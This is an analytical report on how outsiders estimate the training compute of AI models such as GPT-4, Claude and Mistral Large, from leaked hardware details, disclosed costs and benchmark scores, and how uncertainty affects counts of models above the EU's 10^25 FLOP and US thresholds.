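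Utilisation can be measured by counting only the computation that goes into training the model, or by counting everything the chips calculate, including results they recompute to save memory. Epoch prefers the narrower measure, which also fits the European Commission's guidelines more closely. The broader measure would tend to give too high a compute estimate.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is the best-known closed model that Epoch has estimated from hardware. The inputs in common use come from a leak. In July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, described the model for subscribers to SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip industry. They said their information came "from many sources", without naming them. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a summary of leaked details that is freely available online, gives about 25,000 A100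 chips, 90 to 100 days and a utilisation of 32% to 36%. With 95 days and a utilisation of one third, the calculation is:

25,000 × (3.12 × 10^14) × 1/3 × (95 × 86,400) = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The summary's own total is 2.15 × 10^25, and Epoch also lists 2.1 × 10^25. Only one of the four inputs, the chip's peak speed, is public. The leaked utilisation is at least believable because it falls within the usual range, and the summary attributes the low value partly to frequent failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies. The number of chips and the training time are harder to check. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), an Epoch analysis, still uses a training time of 90 to 100 days.

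If the leaked ranges are correct, the total lies between 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25. The greater risk is that one of the inputs is wrong. The number of chips is probably the most important input to check, and an error in it changes the total by the same percentage. With the other inputs unchanged, GPT-4 would fall below 10^25 only if OpenAI had used fewer than about 11,700 chips, less than half the leaked number.

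Applying the first formula to the leaked design provides a check on the hardware estimate. According to *GPT 4*, another page of leaked details, the model has about 1.8 trillion parameters, mostly in 16 experts. Each token passes through two experts of about 111 billion parameters each and roughly 55 billion shared parameters, or about 280 billion in all. OpenAI trained the model on about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats. Six times 280 billion times 13 trillion is 2.2 × 10^25, very close to the hardware estimate. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters by mistake would give 1.4 × 10^26, enough to put GPT-4 above the US threshold as well.

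The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figures may all come from the same informants, or whoever compiled them may have calculated some from the others. The agreement does show that the leaked account is internally consistent, whereas a carelessly invented one might not be.

An error in the estimate for GPT-4 would also affect estimates for other models. Inflection AI said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute. Taken literally, this gives 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but if GPT-4 used 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2.5 would be above the EU's threshold.

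Hardware estimates can be stronger when the developer talks openly about its chips. Epoch estimates 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, based on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by the company and its owner, Elon Musk. Even if that estimate were three times too high, the model would still be above 10^26 FLOP.

### The cost of training

Some developers reveal only what a training run cost. Dividing the cost by the price of using one chip for an hour gives the number of chip-hours, which then goes into the hardware formula:

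C = (cost ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

Epoch used this method for Mistral Large, which the French company Mistral released in February 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Wall Street Journal that the model cost around $20 million to train, according to Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024). Epoch combined this figure with prices from the cloud provider Scaleway to estimate that training used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

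One set of inputs that gives this result is $1.90 per H100-hour and a utilisation of 30%. At that price, $20 million pays for about 10.5 million chip-hours. The H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the total is:

(1.05 × 10^7) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The price of an H100-hour is a large source of uncertainty, and halving it doubles the estimated compute. Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 when it estimated OpenAI's spending on compute. At $3, with utilisation still at 30%, Mistral's budget would buy only 7.1 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold. At $1.50 and 50% utilisation, it would buy 2.4 × 10^25.

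It is also unclear what the $20 million covers. If it includes failed runs, experiments or salaries, less was spent on the final run and the estimate is too high. But Mensch was promoting Mistral as a company that needs little capital, and compared its costs with $50 million or more for OpenAI's models. That gave him a reason to quote a low figure, which would make the estimate too low. The evidence is too weak to place Mistral Large on either side of 10^25 with confidence.

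Anthropic gave an even vaguer figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it released in February 2025. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, described it as one of the first of a new generation of models. Anthropic then contacted him to say that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model. Epoch used the cost to estimate the training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

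The range is so wide because it depends on uncertain assumptions. The table shows the estimates from three plausible sets of assumptions if Anthropic used H100 chips. Training with 8-bit numbers doubles the chips' peak speed.

| Total cost | Price per H100-hour | Utilisation | Number format | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $3.00 | 30% | 16-bit | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| $40 million | $2.00 | 40% | 16-bit | 2.8 × 10^25 |
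| $50 million | $1.50 | 50% | 8-bit | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The cost accounts for less than a factor of two between the first and last rows. Price, utilisation and number format each contribute about as much, and together they multiply the result by 11. If Anthropic used other chips, both the price and the peak speed would change. The top of the range conflicts with Anthropic's other statement, so that statement gives outsiders better evidence about the US threshold than the cost does. There is no such statement about the EU's threshold. The model is probably above 10^25, as estimated, but a budget of $20 million with the first row's other assumptions would give only 7.1 × 10^24.

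Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used a similar phrase about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes him as saying that the model cost "a few $10M's to train" and that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. This suggests that the EU's count would not need to include compute for private synthetic data from a bigger model. Epoch based its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 × 10^25, mainly on test scores. The estimate is close to Epoch's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but neither confirms the other because they are for different models.

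### What the confidence labels mean

Epoch labels each record Confident, Likely or Speculative to show how far off it might be. Since a June 2024 revision, recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog*, each label has stood for a 90% confidence interval, a range that Epoch expects to contain the true value about nine times in ten.

The list of models above 10^25 instead uses the labels high-precision, low-precision and speculative. These appear to match the three levels in order, and the table assumes they do.

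| Label on the list | Label in the documentation | 90% range, in either direction | Range for an estimate of 2 × 10^25 | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-precision | Confident | Factor of 3 | 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 | The developer reports the figure, or reports everything but utilisation |
| Low-precision | Likely | Factor of 10 | 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 | Another important detail is ambiguous, such as the number format |
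| Speculative | Speculative | Factor of 31 | 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 | Estimators have to guess at both the chips and the training time |

Even a "high-precision" estimate can be off by a factor of three, which is far wider than the 30% error that the European Commission allows providers. But the evidence for a particular model can be much better than its label suggests. Llama 3.1 405B is labelled high-precision, which would nominally allow anything from 1.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, but both inputs are published, so the real uncertainty is much smaller.

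Epoch also applies the two sets of labels inconsistently. GPT-4 is low-precision on the list, but the documentation uses it as an example of a Speculative estimate because the inputs came from secondhand reports. A factor of 31 would put GPT-4's compute anywhere between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also low-precision, although Epoch's calculated range for it extends only a factor of three in each direction. Some speculative entries, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure. Epoch lists them because it thinks they probably exceed 10^25.

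In the full database, one label covers a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, and reflects whichever is least certain, usually the compute. For a model near a threshold, the notes that Epoch publishes with many entries are more useful than the label because they list the inputs, which a reader can change.

The labels also don't reflect differences in what the estimates include. Epoch intends its totals to include both pretraining and fine-tuning, but it has a separate fine-tuning figure for only 260 models, so some estimates may cover pretraining alone.

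### Other public trackers

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* also charts training compute and marks each figure as reported by the developer or estimated. Its data come from Epoch, most recently in November 2026, so it should repeat any errors in Epoch's figures. Our World in Data counts a figure as reported if "Reported" is among the methods Epoch lists for it, even if Epoch also used an estimate.

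Independent evidence is more likely to come from journalists and industry analysts, though their work is less systematic than a database. Trackers often depend on this work, as Epoch did for GPT-4, so two trackers that gave the same figure for that model could both be relying on the same leak.

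## Estimating compute from benchmark scores and other indirect signs

For many closed models, outsiders don't know the size, the training data, the chips or the cost. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues listed 86 such models as "unconfirmed", in a separate table from the 81 whose compute they could estimate. By mid-2025, Epoch had gone further in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, where seven compute estimates come mainly from test scores and two more combine scores with other evidence. Another eight models have no estimate, and Epoch includes them because of how well they perform and how much hardware their developers have.

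### Benchmark imputation

Benchmark imputation means inferring a model's training compute from its test scores, using other models whose compute is known. It relies on the relationship between compute and scores, which Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined across 11 model architectures in 36 sizes. As compute increased, overall scores on two large sets of tests rose along a fairly smooth S-curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the maximum.

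Epoch AI applied the method to closed language models in four steps:

1. Collect scores on benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA, both for models of known compute and for the models to be estimated.
2. Keep only the reference models that are at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, meaning that they score at least as well for their compute as a curve fitted to the Llama 3 models alone.
3. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the reference models' scores and compute.
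4. Find the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score, and take the median across all the benchmarks.

A simple sigmoid for a score s between 0 and 1 is:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(log C − m)))

C is the training compute, log is the logarithm to base 10, m is the value of log C at which a model scores 50%, and a sets how steep the curve is. Solving for compute gives:

log C = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / a

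Suppose a benchmark has m = 24.5 and a = 1.5 (invented values). A score of 65% then implies 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP and a score of 70% implies 1.2 × 10^25, so a difference of five percentage points can move a model across the EU's threshold. The estimate is even more sensitive near the top of the curve, where 95% implies 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP and 97% implies 6.6 × 10^26. Benchmarks that a model has almost solved are therefore nearly useless for estimating its compute, and taking the median estimate across benchmarks limits the effect of any one of them.

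The second step matters because older, less efficient models needed more compute to reach any given score, so including them would raise every estimate. Epoch expected the closed models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be more efficient than Llama 3, so even the restricted curves may somewhat overestimate their compute.

### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch tested the method by leaving out models of known compute, estimating their compute from the remaining models, and comparing the estimates with the known values. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The last three rows of the table appear to be the three sizes of Llama 3, which Epoch left out together.

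| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
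| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

Two of these models, Qwen2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3, were trained with slightly less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the method placed both above it. Two cases can't establish an error rate, but they are the only models in the table close to the threshold. An outsider with only their test scores would have wrongly added both to the count.

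The table doesn't show how often the method makes the opposite mistake, because its only model above the threshold is the largest Llama 3, which exceeds it almost fourfold. Most of Epoch's imputed figures are lower than that model's compute. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, are both at 1.6 × 10^25, and an error of average size would put either of them below the threshold, at about 7 × 10^24.

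The test also covers only models whose compute is known, many of which have published weights. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the reference models will tend to score higher than closed models trained with the same compute, and the curves will tend to underestimate closed models' compute.

The imputed figure for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. This looks like a serious underestimate, though probably for a different reason. For a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, the hardware formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Even the low end is about twice the imputed figure and above the US threshold.

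GPT-4.5's price agrees with the evidence about the chips. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input as for GPT-4o's and ten times as much for its output. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, thinks the higher price probably reflects the model's size. The two models' imputed compute figures differ by a factor of only 1.7. Price is weak evidence, though, since a company can charge whatever customers will pay.

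GPT-4.5 seems to have performed poorly for its compute. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Test scores alone can't distinguish a very large, inefficient model from a smaller, efficient one.

### Why the curves go out of date

Because algorithms keep improving, a curve fitted to older models overestimates the training compute of newer ones. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 outperformed older ones trained with the same amount of compute on two benchmarks.

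Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability number for each model. They then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, the researchers compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, because models in one family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

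At that rate, a model released a year after the reference models and imputed at 4 × 10^25 FLOP would actually have used about 7 × 10^24. But the rate is too uncertain to justify correcting old curves by dividing by six for each year. The central estimate was 4, 5 or 20, depending on which Llama family supplied k, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. Across that range, the same model's corrected compute could be anywhere from 8 × 10^23 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

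A better estimate of the rate would need compute figures for recent closed models. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a contributor notes that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, estimates a much faster rate than six per year, but acknowledges that leaving out closed models affects the results. For example, OpenAI's o1 plausibly reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and with less compute, but there is no good estimate of o1's compute.

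Epoch declined to impute a compute figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because it came out later than the other models and the result would probably have been too high. It did impute one for GPT-4.5, released the same month. That figure should also have been too high because the curves were old, but the hardware evidence suggests it is too low. A model's release date therefore doesn't reliably indicate even whether an estimate is too high or too low.

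Using the Epoch Capabilities Index to update the method would require a conversion from index scores to training compute, which Epoch AI does not provide and which would still need values for k and b. The index, which grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues, measures capability and puts old and new models on one scale. Epoch AI's *Publications* describes a November 2026 change that gave the index better-justified uncertainty estimates through a Bayesian model. Epoch AI also warns against using imputed compute figures to study how compute affects scores, since those figures already come from the scores. New curves would therefore require new models whose compute is known independently.

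### Reasoning models and distilled models

Epoch doesn't use imputation for reasoning models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The computation they do while answering raises their scores without adding to their training compute. A developer can often raise the same model's score by letting it work longer.

Reasoning training has also changed how compute relates to scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training methods can match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million for the same performance, while post-training spending stays at $2 million. Epoch calls the factor of ten a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

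Imputing compute from the capability scores in Ho and colleagues could produce badly wrong estimates. They score o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at 2.16 on its high setting and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. With k at 0.168, that gap implies 28 times as much compute, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP if GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25. Adjusting for a year and a half of algorithmic progress at six times a year lowers the estimate to 4 × 10^25, but Epoch thinks o1-mini probably used less than 10^25 because it is small.

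Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet provide a cleaner comparison. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any post-training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Equal losses don't prove equal compute, but they suggest that most of the improvement came after pretraining. An outsider using old curves relating scores to compute would have attributed the improvement to a much larger training run.

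Distillation causes a similar problem, because a small distilled model can score far better than its own training compute would suggest. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes companies using unauthorised distillation to imitate frontier models for a fraction of the development time and cost. The EU's guidelines leave the parent model's training out of the distilled model's total, so imputation could place a distilled model above 10^25 when its legal total is well below. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation because the final training run isn't the only source of such a model's ability.

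### Models with no figure

When Epoch can't calculate or impute a figure, it infers that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP if the model performs at least as well as another model thought to be above that threshold and its developer has enough hardware to train at that scale. Epoch compares o1 and o3 with GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The first part has some statistical support. *Is there “Secret Sauce” in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and found that higher training compute accounts for 80–90% of the performance differences at the frontier. Away from the frontier, developers' own efficiency advantages matter more. This makes the result less useful for the EU's threshold, since a model at GPT-4o's level was no longer at the frontier by 2025.

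A better model need not have used more training compute. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many tasks, including coding. Ho and colleagues rate the small reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini well above GPT-4o, and OpenAI has plenty of hardware, so Epoch's argument would wrongly place them above the threshold. Epoch leaves them out only because they are small, and it can't do the same for a closed model whose size is unknown.

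But the new model only needs to have used more than 10^25 FLOP, not as much compute as the older model it is compared with. The argument is therefore stronger the further the older model is above the threshold.

| Model without a figure | Comparison model | Estimated compute of comparison model (FLOP) | Efficiency gain that would bring the new model down to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6.4 times |
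| o1 and o3 | GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.6 times |
| Sora and Veo 2 | Movie Gen | Slightly under 10^25 | None needed |

At the central rate of six times a year, algorithmic progress would use up the margin for the Gemini models in about three months and the margin for o1 and o3 in about nine. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro more than a year after announcing Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the comparison alone is weak evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is above the threshold, particularly as the figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro is itself imputed. GPT-4.1 is a stronger case, and stronger still if GPT-4.5 used more than 10^26.

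The case that o3 exceeds the EU threshold is stronger if OpenAI built it directly on GPT-4o or a larger model, because the EU would then count the base model's pretraining compute too. Algorithmic progress after GPT-4o wouldn't matter in that case. But the test scores can't establish which base model OpenAI used.

Epoch also uses comparisons of this kind to raise or produce figures. Inflection AI's comparison with GPT-4 implies that Inflection-2.5 was trained with 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch lists it at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead, assuming that it used at least as much compute as Inflection-2 because it performs better. This is a weak reason to override the developer's own comparison, since one would expect a later model from the same company to use better algorithms.

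For Claude Opus 4, Epoch started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assumed that Anthropic had scaled up its next generation, and allowed for Opus being the larger model. Epoch estimated a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and listed a figure of 1.5 × 10^26. The model is very likely above the EU's threshold if those assumptions are roughly right, but whether it is above the US threshold is close to a guess.

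### What a developer's hardware can show

Limited hardware is good evidence that a model falls below a compute threshold. A company without access to thousands of chips can't have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, however well the model performs. Epoch applied this reasoning to Recraft V3, an image generator that ranked near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025 but whose developer probably lacked the resources for such a run.

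The same evidence barely narrows the possibilities for the largest companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* converts OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, that hardware could perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in roughly four hours. OpenAI could therefore have trained almost any of its recent models above the threshold, including the small ones that Epoch believes are below it. Epoch's estimate of Anthropic's hardware is less certain.

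Some outsiders nevertheless estimate a particular model's training compute from hardware. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, suggests about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It assumes that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, which gives 1.3 × 10^27. The arithmetic is sound, but the share of Anthropic's chips used and the length of the run are assumptions. A third of the chips running for half the time would give about 2 × 10^26.

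Hardware and strong performance together don't establish that a model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs either. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, 2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that.

### Video generators

Epoch had no curves to fit for video models, so it compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported training compute is slightly under 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 did better than Movie Gen in comparisons that included user preference tests. Since both companies also had large amounts of hardware, Epoch concluded that the two models probably used more than 10^25 FLOP.

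This is the weakest of the comparisons, because the reference model is below the threshold. A developer even slightly more efficient than Meta could have made a better model and still stayed below 10^25. User preference also depends on things other than compute, such as choice of training videos and visual style. With only one reference model, Epoch couldn't estimate how much extra compute a given lead in preference represents.

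The estimate ends up depending mostly on the developer's hardware. Kling and Seedance, two other video generators, also perform well. Epoch judged from the available chips that they were probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, but put them among the models it couldn't confidently rule out as exceeding that threshold.

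## How models near the threshold are classified

Training-compute estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, but each model must be counted as either above or below the threshold. Epoch AI decides mainly by its best estimate. Its mid-2025 list includes 33 models: 25 with estimates of 10^25 FLOP or more, and eight that it judged to be above that level without a numerical estimate. It also kept a list of 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

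### The models Epoch could not rule out

Some of the 22 models have an estimate below 10^25 with a confidence interval that extends above it. Epoch had too little information to estimate the others, but suspected from their leaderboard ranks and their developers' resources that they might have passed the threshold. The text published with the list names only two of them, the video generators Kling and Seedance.

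The interval test would produce a much longer list if applied literally. Epoch AI's middle confidence label means a 90% range of a factor of 10 in either direction, so any estimate above 10^24 with that label has a range that reaches 10^25. A 2026 table from Epoch AI lists Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 1.2 × 10^24 with that label, so its range extends to 1.2 × 10^25. But by the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters would need more than 200 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, about 13 times as many as Meta used for the 405-billion-parameter version. Epoch presumably used judgement as well as the intervals to arrive at 22.

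The second list covers only one side of the threshold. Many of the 33 counted models are just as uncertain, but they are not separated from the clear cases. At the labels' nominal widths, only three have ranges entirely above 10^25: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth (which Meta was still training at the time) and xAI's Grok-3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 also do under the narrower ranges that Epoch worked out for them. The other 28 either have ranges that reach down to the threshold or have no figure.

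Epoch's earlier lists separated models by whether their compute was known, not by which side of the threshold they were probably on. To build the "unconfirmed" table in 2024, Rahman and colleagues took models published since 2022 with unknown compute. They dropped any with fewer than 3 billion parameters or 10 billion training data points, and any fine-tuned from another model. They inspected the rest by hand, looking for hardware or capabilities that suggested less than 10^23 FLOP. By October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP and 94 more that likely did.

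Adding those two numbers gives a reasonable central estimate. Adding 33 and 22 gives 55, which is closer to an upper limit for the publicly known models, because Epoch thinks the 22 are probably below the threshold. Under the 2024 practice, the eight models without a figure, including OpenAI's o1 and Sora, would have been in the separate table instead of the main count.

### Cases close to 10^25

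Epoch counts models trained with "at least" 10^25 FLOP, while the AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25. A model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP would therefore be in Epoch's count but outside the presumption. This could matter only for Inflection-2, whose rounded figure is about 10^25, though its true total is almost certainly not exactly that.

Inflection-2.5 is counted only because of a judgement by Epoch AI. Epoch raised its training-compute figure for the model from 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 40% of GPT-4's compute, to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP to match the figure reported for Inflection-2.

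The company's statement that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute suggests that the model falls below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Leaked details about GPT-4 imply that it used 1.9 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so Inflection-2.5 would have used 7.6 to 9.6 × 10^24. It could still have passed the threshold if the company rounded down to 40%, since 45% of the highest GPT-4 estimate is about 1.1 × 10^25.

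Epoch's minimum would hold if Inflection AI had made Inflection-2.5 by continuing to train Inflection-2, because its training compute would then include the earlier run. But under Epoch's written convention, Inflection-2.5 shouldn't then have its own row. It should add one to the count of models only if it came from a new run that reached 10^25 FLOP by itself, and the evidence for that is weak.

Epoch estimates that three models each used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on quite different evidence. It inferred the figure for Mistral Large from a remark about cost. For Huawei's Pangu Ultra and Aramco Metabrain AI, from the Saudi oil company Aramco, it used the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Pangu Ultra has the best evidence of the three because its developers also compared their compute use with that of other models. Any of the three would fall below the threshold if its estimate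 were only 10% too high. The two estimates based on parameters and data may be more likely to be too low, since the formula leaves out some of the computation (about 8% for Llama 3.1 405B).

Such omissions can decide the classification of a well-documented model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro isn't closed, so its details are public. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens of pretraining data:

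6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI lists the same figure, so the best estimate puts the model below the EU's threshold. Rounding in the two inputs can't change that, because even the largest values that round to 49 billion and 33 trillion give slightly less than 10^25. But the figure covers only pretraining. DeepSeek then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and distilled them into a single model.

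DeepSeek-V4-Pro is above 10^25 if the post-training that counts added just over 3% to its pretraining compute. If post-training took about 20% of the total, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25. Whether the model is legally above the threshold may depend on which steps count. The European Commission's guidelines let a developer leave out the training of a parent model used in distillation, which might exclude the training of the specialist models distilled into V4-Pro. The final distillation has to be included because it updates V4-Pro's own weights.

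The same table lists Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, with the weakest label. A count based on best estimates would include Qwen3-Max and exclude DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro is probably more likely to be above the threshold.

Best estimates also change. In mid-2025, Epoch AI used test scores to estimate GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The 2026 table puts it at 3.8 × 10^26, almost six times as much, which is above the US threshold as well. The new figure is consistent with the hardware that Epoch assumed when it estimated OpenAI's spending. The 2026 table gives no compute figure for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which Epoch had counted using imputed estimates.

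### From an estimate to a probability

A yes-or-no count treats 1.1 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 alike. A probability keeps the difference between them:

P(above) = Φ((log10 estimate − log10 threshold) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50%, and a distance of 1 gives 84%. σ is the standard deviation of the error, measured in powers of ten. The formula assumes that errors on a logarithmic scale follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so an estimate is as likely to be double the true figure as half of it. Epoch does not publish such probabilities for its list, and the ones below are illustrative.

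For benchmark imputation, σ can be estimated from Epoch's tests on models of known compute, where the average error was a factor of 2.2. The base-10 logarithm of 2.2 is 0.34, and in a normal distribution the average error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so σ is about 0.43. This may be slightly too high, because the 2.2 appears to be a simple average of the factors in seven tests. Averaging their logarithms instead would give a σ of about 0.37. Seven tests are too few to estimate σ precisely, and closed models may be harder to estimate than the models in the tests.

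Epoch's imputed estimate for both Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro was 1.6 × 10^25. This is 0.20 above the 10^25 threshold on the logarithmic scale, or 0.47 standard deviations, which gives each model a 68% chance of being above the threshold.

Epoch's labels each imply a value of σ, because a 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations in each direction. The table shows four estimates of training compute and, for each, the chance that the true value is above 10^25.

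| Estimate (FLOP) | High-precision label (σ = 0.29) | Benchmark imputation (σ = 0.43) | Low-precision label (σ = 0.61) | Speculative label (σ = 0.91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | 15% | 24% | 31% | 37% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 56% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| 1.6 × 10^25 | 76% | 68% | 63% | 59% |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | 97% | 90% | 82% | 73% |

Weaker evidence moves every model's chance of exceeding the threshold towards 50%. The label hardly matters for the three models at 1.1 × 10^25, whose chances are only slightly above 50% in every column. Epoch's adjustment to Inflection-2.5, which has the low-precision label, raises its chance from 45% to 50%, but in the published count it changes the model from uncounted to counted.

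The formula is a poor guide when the direction of the error is known. It gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a 49% chance, but that model's inputs are public, and the estimate omits post-training compute, which can only raise the total. Estimators should correct for such omissions before calculating a probability.

### Expected counts

Adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold gives the expected count, the average number of models that would turn out to be above it. This can differ from the number of models whose best estimates are above the threshold. Here is an invented list of eight models, all with imputed estimates and a σ of 0.43.

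| Estimate (FLOP) | Counted on best estimate | Chance of being above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^24 | No | 18% |
| 5 × 10^24 | No | 24% |
| 6 × 10^24 | No | 30% |
| 8 × 10^24 | No | 41% |
| 9 × 10^24 | No | 46% |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | 54% |
| 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes | 68% |
| 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | 90% |
| Total | 3 | 3.7 |

The five models estimated to be below the threshold add a total of 1.6 to the expected count, while uncertainty about the other three subtracts only 0.9. If most of the estimates were just above the threshold, uncertainty would lower the expected count instead.

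Epoch's main list leaves out every model with an estimate below 10^25. With σ taken from each model's label, about 19 of the 25 models that have an estimate would be expected to exceed the threshold. This is probably somewhat low, since the labels understate the evidence for some models. GPT-4, for example, contributes only 0.70 to the count, although leaked details put its training compute at 1.9 × 10^25 or more. If the 22 models on the second list had a one-in-four chance of exceeding the threshold on average, they would add 5.5 and bring the total almost back to 25.

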